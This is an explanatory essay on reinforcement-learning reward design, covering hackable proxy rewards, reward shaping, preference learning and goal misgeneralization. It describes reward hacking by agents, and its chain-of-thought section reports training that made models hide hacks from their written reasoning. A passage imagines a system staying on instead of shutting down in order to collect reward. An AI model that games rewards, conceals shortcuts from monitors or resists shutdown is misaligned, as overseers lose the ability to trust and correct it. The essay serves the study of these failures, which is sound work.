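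The experts also tended to assign rewards according to how good each situation was on its own, whereas the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time. Suppose a designer gives 1 for each step on which the agent is fed, 0.6 for each step on which it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for each step on which it is both. These values rank the three conditions sensibly. But if the agent eats for 10 steps, walks to the water hungry and thirsty for 10, and walks back hungry but not thirsty for 10, it earns 10 + 0 + 6 = 16 over 30 steps, or 0.53 per step. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats earns more, at 0.6 per step. This error would be present from the start, whereas overfitting might show up when someone changes the algorithm.

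### When a stand-in is safe to optimise

Perhaps an imperfect reward is good enough as long as it never points the wrong way. Skalse and colleagues made this idea precise. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected returns under each reward function. If one function is the true reward, which captures what the designers want, and the other is the proxy used in training, then switching between these policies can raise the proxy return while lowering the true one. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and no improvement on the proxy can ever make things worse.

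In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the designers reward it only for the attic and bedroom, this proxy reward is unhackable, meaning that it is never higher for a set of rooms that is truly worse. If they reward it only for the attic, the proxy gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although cleaning both is worth more. Ignoring differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy gives a higher reward for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen, although together they are worth only 2.5.

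In these examples the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. An actor trained by policy gradient normally keeps some randomness, and then even the safe cases fail. Under the proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else has an expected proxy reward and an expected true reward of 0.5 each. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy reward of 0 but a true reward of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

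Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the set of possible policies includes every randomised one, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Each reward function therefore has one direction, among the changes in visit counts that the environment allows, in which its return rises fastest. Let u be this direction for the true reward and v for the proxy, both scaled to length 1. Moving the visit counts slightly in the direction v − u changes the two returns in proportion to

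proxy: v · (v − u) = 1 − u · v
true reward: u · (v − u) = u · v − 1.

Unless u and v are the same, the first number is positive and the second is negative. So there is always some small change in behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

The result still holds if the designers consider only policies with close to the highest possible return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Neural-network actors may fit neither case. A network with fewer weights than there are states may be able to represent only a lower-dimensional subset of all randomised policies, and the theorem doesn't cover such subsets. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a subset where an unhackable simplification works and another where it fails.

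They acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a policy with a poor proxy return and an excellent true return as a problem, even if training would never find it. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. Their theorem proves that a harmful direction exists, but not that training will take it. For evidence on whether it does, they cite 2022 experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some, the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then suddenly collapsed, so early success is weak evidence that a proxy is safe.

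Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more forgiving definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Small disagreements between the proxy and the true reward therefore don't count unless optimisation leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

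### Tasks that no reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that for some tasks no correct reward function exists if the reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. In the cases discussed so far, a correct reward function existed but the designers failed to write it.

A robot walks back and forth between two rooms and switches the light on or off in whichever room it enters. Its designers want a light on in at least one room and don't mind which. Three policies are acceptable (on-on, on-off and off-on) and one is not (off-off). The robot's state records only which room it is in. If on-on and on-off earn the same return, the reward in the second room must be the same whether the robot switches the light on or off. If on-on and off-on also earn the same return, the same must be true in the first room.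 Off-off then earns the same return as the other three policies. Abel and colleagues give an abstract two-state example with the same structure.

Designers can get around this by allowing the acceptable policies to differ in return. A reward of 1 for each light turned on then ranks off-off last, but it makes the robot prefer two lights to one. Designers can also add both lights to the state and give a reward whenever at least one is on. Abel and colleagues study tasks defined by sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies, and rankings of individual runs, and they find that some tasks of each kind cannot be expressed as a reward. They also provide efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists.

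The theorem explains few of the failures in practice. Seven reward functions for driving scored a crash higher than a parked car, though the task did not require this. Designers can make any single fixed policy optimal by rewarding the agent for the action that policy would take in each state. But this requires them to specify the right action for every state, and if they could do that, they would have little need for reinforcement learning.

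### Errors that do little harm

Skalse and colleagues asked whether any route leads to a worse policy. The route training takes also depends on where the actor starts, and some errors in the reward lie far from that route. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied this for policy-gradient training of language models, in a simplified setting where the model answers a single question and the reward applies to the whole answer.

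Each answer's probability depends on a score, and a higher score makes it more likely. When the answers share no features, the score of an answer y changes at the rate

π(y) × (reward of y − average reward),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and the average is over the model's own answers. The difference in brackets is the advantage.

This formula makes two kinds of error mostly harmless. If an answer gets the wrong reward but that reward is still below the initial average, training makes the answer less likely. This does no damage unless the answer was the best one, or it resembles highly rewarded answers and becomes more likely along with them. An error also has little effect if the model hardly ever gives the answer, because π(y) is then close to zero. But to keep the same level of safety, the answer's initial probability has to shrink exponentially with the length of training,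 so a long run can eventually reach errors that a short one would have missed.

An error in the reward can even help. Suppose the best answer deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1, and the model initially gives them 1%, 20% and 79% of the time. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best answer has become even rarer, and progress nearly stops. If the designers had wrongly given the mediocre answer −1, its score would have fallen slightly from the start, and only the best answer's score would have risen. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough initially.

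The same mechanism can make training stall on a bad answer that is common and mistakenly gets a middling reward, even though the best answer still has the highest reward.

One experiment compared two rewards for training the small language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and nothing otherwise. When the model started out much better at one instruction than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

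The theory assumes exact gradients and one-step tasks, so it doesn't apply directly to the CoastRunners boat, which needed a long sequence of well-timed turns and earned its reward from many separate hits. Even for language models, the theory's predictive power is modest. Shang and colleagues used it to improve a standard accuracy measure for reward models, then tested how well the new measure predicted which of 13 reward models would train a language model best. It usually predicted better than the old measure, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

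### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the *chain of thought*, helps developers notice when a model is cheating on a task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a Google report from October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought.

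Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

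The designers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty applied to text about shortcuts. A shortcut that the model discussed got a lower rating than the same shortcut without the discussion, so training made the silent version relatively more likely. The policy gradient is enough to explain this result, so there is no need to assume that the model wanted to hide something or sought reward for its own sake.

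This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in larger runs. When Google excluded the reasoning from the penalty in a similar run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

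*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several incidents in which Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. Redwood warns that misleading reasoning may now lead developers to conclude wrongly that a model's bad behaviour was unintentional. Later models could inherit the problem if developers start training them on the affected models' reasoning. Redwood adds that Anthropic had not made protecting written reasoning a top priority because the safety claims in its risk report didn't rely much on it.

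## Rewarding a useful state as if it were the goal

Designers often know which states are promising before the agent does. In the corridor, square 4 is a good place to be because the coin is one step away. This is a fact about value, so it belongs in the critic. But designers write the reward function by hand, not the critic, so they may put the hint there instead. They have good reason to help, since an agent moving at random in a much longer corridor would rarely find the coin.

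Some tasks have rules that define the goal, which makes it easy to keep reward and value separate, but most do not. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of chess, where a player cares about protecting the queen only because it helps to win. A suitable reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

### A checkpoint that pays

Suppose the coin on square 5 still pays 10 and ends the run, the discount factor is still 0.9, and the designers make square 4 a checkpoint that pays 3 every time the agent steps onto it. An agent on the checkpoint can take the coin and earn 10. It can also step back to square 3, which pays nothing, and return to the checkpoint for another 3. If it does this for ever, it earns

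0.9 × 3 + 0.9³ × 3 + 0.9⁵ × 3 + … = 2.7 / (1 − 0.81) = 14.2.

The best policy under this reward never takes the coin. A critic that valued square 4 at 14.2 would be correct, and so would an actor that kept stepping off that square and back onto it.

For a checkpoint reward of c, looping beats finishing when 0.9c / 0.19 is more than 10, so the fault begins at about 2.1. The change is abrupt. With a reward of 2.0 the best policy goes straight to the coin, and with 2.2 it never finishes. The threshold also depends on the discount factor:

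c = 10(1 − γ²) / γ.

It is 15 when γ is 0.5 but only 0.2 when γ is 0.99.

Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the case to a few states in which every step gives a reward of −1 and a step in the right direction adds 3. A step forward followed by a step back then gives a total reward of 1.

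The designers could reward only the agent's first visit to the checkpoint. The state would then have to record whether the agent had already received that reward, with a similar record for every other intermediate reward they added.

### Paying for progress

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give hints without creating loops. The designers choose a number Φ(s), the *potential*, for each state s, to express how promising the state is. For a step from s to s′, they add to the ordinary reward the discounted change in potential:

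F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

*Potential-based reward shaping* adds a term that rewards the agent for moving to a more promising state and penalizes it for leaving. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designers choose.

Klassen presents a proof based on the equation that links each state's value to the next one's. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gets there by adding up the shaping rewards over a run of N steps:

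[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᴺΦ(s_N) − γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the run ends in a state with a potential of 0, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) is 0. If the run never ends, that term shrinks towards 0, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

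In the corridor, let the potential be 3 on the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else. Stepping off the checkpoint now earns 0 − 3 = −3, and stepping back on earns 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. An agent that loops for ever earns

−3 + 0.9 × 2.7 − 0.9² × 3 + 0.9³ × 2.7 − … = −3,

because each gain of 2.7 cancels the loss that follows it. Taking the coin earns 10 − 3 = 7.

| From the checkpoint | Coin reward only | 3 for every entry | Potential of 3 |
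|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Step off and on for ever | 0 | 14.2 | −3 |

The hint still helps an untrained agent. An agent that starts on square 1 earns 2.7 when it first reaches the checkpoint, before it has ever encountered the coin.

Such a hint has the same effect on learning as a better first guess in the critic. Suppose one agent has shaping rewards and a critic that starts at 0 everywhere, while another has no shaping and a critic that starts at 3 on square 4. For the step onto square 4, the temporal-difference error is 2.7 + 0 − 0 for the shaped agent and 0.9 × 3 − 0 for the other, which are both 2.7. For the step onto the coin, the errors are (10 − 3) + 0 − 0 and 10 + 0 − 3, which are both 7. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that the errors stay equal as long as the two agents have the same experiences.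 The proof is for Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state, and Wiewiora extends it to other temporal-difference methods. If the critic is a list of numbers, designers can write the hint into the list. Setting the starting values of a neural network is harder, so shaping may still be useful there.

### What the shaping theorem leaves open

The cancellation requires a potential of 0 wherever a run stops. Grześ gives an example with two endings that give rewards of 0 and 100 and have potentials of 1,000 and 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step from a state with potential 0 earns 900 if it reaches the ending with no reward, and 109 if it reaches the one with a reward of 100. The same problem can arise when a time limit cuts runs short, because the last state of each run then counts as an ending, even if the agent can pass through it in other runs.

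The theorem also covers only which policies are best, not how quickly training finds them. Wiewiora warns that a poor potential can slow learning, just as poor starting values can. If the values start too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With it, the critic would only have to learn a value of 0 for every state. Designers who knew that function would have little need for a critic, so in practice they use rough estimates. In one test, Ng and colleagues based their estimate on the distance to the goal, adjusted for a fifth of the agent's moves going astray.

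Other kinds of bonus can work, but Ng and colleagues showed that none is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged without further assumptions about the environment. A plain checkpoint reward of 1 does no harm in this corridor because it is below 2.1, but the designers can calculate that threshold only if they know the layout, the coin's reward and the discount factor. Shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, so it also preserves any mistake in that reward.

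### How much confusion it takes

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) constructs a case in which a small reward for useful steps leads to the worst possible behaviour, even though such a reward encourages the agent to work the way a person would. In the paper, a *terminal goal* is something people want for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something they want because it leads to a terminal goal.

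Their model has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives a reward of 0. From there, an attempt to reach the instrumental goal succeeds with a small probability ε. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The designers want to maximize the long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

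Let M be 20 and ε be 1/15, as in the paper's illustration. An agent that always tries to move on spends, on average, 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two, so its average reward is (20 − 1)/17 ≈ 1.12 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal averages −1, the lowest possible average, and the paper calls such an agent "severely misaligned".

Now suppose the designers train the agent on a mixture of reward and value:

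r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*.

Here r is the true reward, V* is the value under the best policy, and β is the *degree of conflation*, a number between 0 and 1. Because there is no discounting, value means the total amount by which future rewards exceed the long-run average. Only differences in value between states matter, so we can set the common state's value to 0. The instrumental goal then has a value of 16.8, although its reward is −1, and the terminal goal has a value of 18.9.

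With β at 12%, the mixture gives a reward of about 1.13 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and 1.24 for moving on, so the agent moves on, as the designers want. When β rises to 13%, staying yields 1.31 while moving on still yields 1.24. The agent then stays at the instrumental goal permanently, and its average true reward drops from 1.12 to −1.

If M is 1,000 and ε is 1/1,000, the same thing happens at a β of about 0.2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce the worst outcome. They fix the degree first and then choose a fragile enough environment, so the theorem doesn't imply that slight conflation ruins every task.

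Marklund and colleagues trace the fragility to two features of the environment. The agent cannot visit the highly rewarded state often, and it can stay as long as it likes in a promising state whose true reward is well below average. The corridor is similar because the coin ends the run and the agent can return to the checkpoint without limit. The theorem covers only the three-state model, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

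Their best real example comes from experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, in which an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Its reward came from a reward model trained on human judgements. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which fits the diagnosis, though nobody reran the experiment with the value removed from the reward. A related failure in another game, Private Eye, seems to have a different cause. There, the reward model apparently rewarded the agent for almost catching a suspect.

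Marklund and colleagues also describe two imagined cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats compulsive hand-washing by asking patients to hold off for a minute, then for longer. If it gets some reward for each short delay, it may keep asking for short delays, since a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward. In the second, people want a system to shut down, and it gets some reward for steps towards shutting down. The system can then earn more by staying on and repeating those steps.

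### Reading people's judgements as reward

The reward for the top of the ladder came from how the reward model interpreted people's choices; nobody wrote it explicitly. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables or may be looking after their health, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

In the usual method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person compares two short clips of behaviour. The training program assumes that the chance of preferring clip A to clip B is

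σ(total reward in A − total reward in B),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It then looks for the rewards that best explain the choices. Consider two clips that start on square 3 of the corridor, one with a step right and one with a step left. Neither reaches the coin, so under the true reward the formula predicts an even split. But most people would prefer the step right because it leads towards the coin. To explain that preference, the program has to give square 4 a higher reward than square 2.

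Marklund and colleagues show that the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation. This happens when people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and unlimited comparisons connect all the states. With this learned reward, the agent in the three-state model with ε at 1/15 gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.08. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value.

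Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, assume instead that people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, and they reach a milder conclusion. Under this assumption, the learned numbers are advantages relative to the best policy. In the corridor, a step right has an advantage of 0 on every square, while a step back off the checkpoint has an advantage of 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. If the program uses these numbers as rewards, the agent loses 1.9 on each loop and nothing by taking the coin, so it finishes.

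The shaping theorem explains why rewarding advantage differs from rewarding value. An advantage is the true reward plus the discounted change in value, so it is a shaped reward whose potential is the value function. An agent rewarded for value collects reward at every step it spends in a good state, while an agent rewarded for advantage is rewarded for the change and can receive at most 0 in any state.

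The protection depends on that 0, which choices between clips of equal length cannot establish, because adding the same constant to every step leaves the comparisons unchanged. Suppose the learned advantages are all too high by 2. A step off the checkpoint then earns 0.1 and a step back earns 2, so looping forever is worth (0.1 + 0.9 × 2) / 0.19 = 10, while taking the coin earns 2.

Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 small grid tasks, with artificial preferences that followed their account. They compared agents that used the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. They predicted that an agent using the numbers as rewards would never finish if some loop had a positive total, and that it would finish if every loop had a negative total, even in tasks where it should keep going. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and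 73 of those fitted the prediction. Extending the clips with steps after the end of the run, all with a reward of 0, brought the highest number in each state closer to 0, but some error remained.

Earlier experiments had suggested that people's feedback isn't a reward in the technical sense. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho et al., 2015) reports two experiments in which people trained virtual animals. A model that treats feedback as a comment on the action fitted the trainers' feedback better than one that treats it as a quantity for the learner to maximise.

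*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people's feedback also depends on what the learner did before. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. In the first two runs, each worker's dog either crossed the forbidden squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third run, every dog took the roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers rated the first step of that run +9.8 on average if their dog had been crossing forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had been taking the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best one.

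A fixed reward function would give that step the same reward each time. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an action's advantage relative to the learner's current policy, and this advantage shrinks as the learner improves. The match is imperfect because an action the dog always takes has an advantage of 0, not −18.3. The trainers may also have been comparing the dog with the best route.

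Treating a trainer's feedback as reward can make a robot unlearn a skill. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot with TAMER, an existing method that treats each piece of feedback as a sample of the reward for the latest action. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once more for this, and it moved forward, because the single small reward had lowered its estimate of the reward for staying still.

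### When the mistake is harmless

Strong discounting can prevent the loops. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, observed that human trainers tend to give more praise than punishment, which creates "positive circuits" that an agent can repeat to collect more reward. They found that goal-based tasks needed low discount factors for this reason. But a low discount factor also makes the agent neglect distant goals. With γ at 0.5, the coin is worth only 1.25 from square 1.

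Rewarding a means to the goal can also help an agent that learns slowly or plans badly. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) poses the problem of finding the reward that leads a given agent to do best by the designer's own reward, and the two rewards may differ. Marklund and colleagues mention a parallel in evolution, where animals seem to find food and play rewarding in themselves, although both are only indirectly related to genetic fitness.

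An agent cannot loop if each run consists of a single action. Developers have often trained chatbots this way, treating each reply as a complete task. The method works well even on conversations with many turns, where ignoring later turns looks like a mistake. As a partial explanation, Knox and colleagues argue that if the learned scores are really advantages, they already take later turns into account, so choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct. Developers who added up the scores over a whole conversation would have to worry about the unknown constant again, because a positive constant would favour conversations that never end.

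## When the reward is right but the critic and actor learn something else

The CoastRunners boat and the agent at the rewarded checkpoint both did what their reward functions encouraged. In goal misgeneralization, the reward function is correct, but in unfamiliar conditions the agent skilfully pursues a different goal and earns little reward. The main evidence comes from simple video games in which researchers trained an agent and then moved the object that gave the reward.

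### A wrong goal or a lost skill

To tell a wrong goal from a lost skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum measures how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function R, with each R weighted by its prior plausibility, η(R). The second does the same for "devices", fixed rules d that turn an observation into an action without reference to any goal. When the test reward is low, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal if the first sum is larger on average, and has lost its skill if the second is larger.

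They tested the comparison on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led straight to where the goal used to be, the probability of a goal-directed agent was 99.99%. For paths that wandered at random unless they crossed a memorised route, the probability was 7%. The sums needed for this comparison are far too large to compute in a video game, so in their main experiments they looked for a plausible proxy that explained what the agent did.

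Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both kinds of failure in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot around a simulated landscape. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle and collected so many penalties that it would have scored better by getting stuck, even though its inputs included its past rewards. Their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, at least after a little extra training.

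Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for the fault. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over, because otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves. A proxy must also be correlated with the reward during training but not afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets both conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee the fault. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the proxy when it is easier to learn than the real goal, for instance because it depends on simpler features or occurs more often than the reward.

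### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising one. They trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging enemies as well as before.

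The agent still picked up many coins, because they often lay in its path as it ran right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a policy that chose at random among moves to the right. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. In one recording, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

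Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made the agent miss it far less often. Placing it at random in more levels helped further.

Similar faults appeared in two mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner during training still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward did not distinguish colour from shape, so whether this choice was a mistake depends on which one the designers cared about.

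In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and uses up one to open each chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, although they earned no reward themselves.

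### Testing the critic and the actor separately

These results concern the actor's behaviour, but Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's critic. They collected 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's average output. The average was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels would change the critic's output most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the coin did show up occasionally, so it may have had some effect on the critic's output.

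So far, the critic and the actor could both have learned to reach the end wall. The researchers made the wall passable to distinguish this goal from "keep going right". The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's output peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, and dropped once the agent passed through.

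An example with invented values shows why this counts as a disagreement. Suppose the critic's output is 9 just before the wall and 6 beyond it, with the experiment's discount factor of 0.999. Standing still at the wall would give a temporal-difference error of 0.999 × 9 − 9, or about −0.01. Walking through would give 0.999 × 6 − 9, or about −3. According to the critic's values, the agent should have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. But training was over, so the critic no longer influenced the actor.

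Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning that the critic learned a stand-in for the coin and the actor learned a stand-in for the critic's. This is a little oversimplified, since the actor is also trained on real rewards. With their settings (λ = 0.95), however, a reward 50 steps away counts for only about 7% of its value when an action is rated, so early in a level the ratings came mostly from the critic.

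They add that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value function, just as the actor in the corridor learned to step right even though its critic tracked the coin.

There is also reason to expect the critic and actor to learn different features. The critic has to predict how far away the reward is, which calls for landmarks, whereas the actor only has to pick the next move. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. To choose correctly, the actor needs to distinguish only two states, "accept" and "reject". The critic needs more information, because the remaining reward also depends on how many parts are left.

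In PPO agents trained on the suite of games that includes CoinRun, giving the actor and critic separate networks instead of a shared one increased the critic's information about which training level an observation came from by 35% and reduced the actor's by 20%. It also increased the actor's information about which action connected two successive observations by 23% and reduced the critic's by 48%.

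The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared most of their network but had separate output layers, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. Sharing doesn't necessarily remove the conflict, though, because the actor and critic may still work best with different features, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) partly tests what happens when an actor is paired with a good critic. It compared two policies for moving cubes in simulated robot tasks. One policy used a description of the goal learned for predicting value, and the other used a description learned along with the policy itself. The first did significantly worse, even though both received perfect intermediate goals and the value network ranked states reliably. However, the first policy was only less skilled, and neither policy pursued a different goal.

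In other designs, the actor follows the critic closely, even when the critic is wrong. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports an experiment that altered a critic so that its internal representation of one patch of floor matched that of the goal. The agent then often detoured into the patch, even on runs in which it reached the real goal. This critic measures similarity to a goal, unlike the one in CoinRun, so how much the actor and critic disagree probably depends on the training method.

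### What a high value means

The critic's output only predicts the return of the agent's current behaviour, so it goes too far to say that the critic "wanted" the wall, even if the actor "wanted" to go right. On the training levels, an agent near the end wall was about to get the coin, so a high output there was correct. With the coin gone, the same output was a false prediction.

The difference is clearest in a game with a limited supply of reward. An agent that has already collected most of the reward has little left to gain, so an accurate critic assigns its state a low value, even if the game is going well. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a critic that seems to have learned something similar. The study altered parts of the agent's observations, recorded how the critic's predictions changed, and found that the critic used the agent's inventory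 of tools and raw materials to gauge progress through the episode. The method resembles the CoinRun comparison of images with and without a coin, but the study used a different game.

The passable wall test is also ambiguous because training never included the area beyond the wall. The critic's output may have dropped there because the agent had left the wall behind or because the image was unfamiliar. The 950 images support the first explanation, since the critic's output was high at the end of ordinary levels whether or not a coin was visible. Either way, the actor and the critic agreed throughout training and then diverged in this new area. If an agent chose its actions by the critic's score, a misplaced high value would act much more like a goal.

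### Was the training to blame?

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the wall, so a person who had seen only those levels might also have concluded that the goal was to reach the end. On this view the learner did nothing wrong, because several goals fit the training levels and the designers only afterwards counted one of them as correct. Langosco and colleagues largely accept this. They write that underspecified training makes the failure unavoidable in CoinRun and the mazes if the learner's built-in tendencies don't match the designers' intentions.

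Small accidents can decide which goal an agent learns when training leaves it open. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line. They had noticed that the original game shrank its images so much that lines vanished about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. After they corrected this, most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

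When a green line replaced the red one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although the agents differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights and training levels. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light. The agents apparently learned to find the line through one of these colour channels, more or less arbitrarily, so their apparent preference for shape was partly a preference for green. Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

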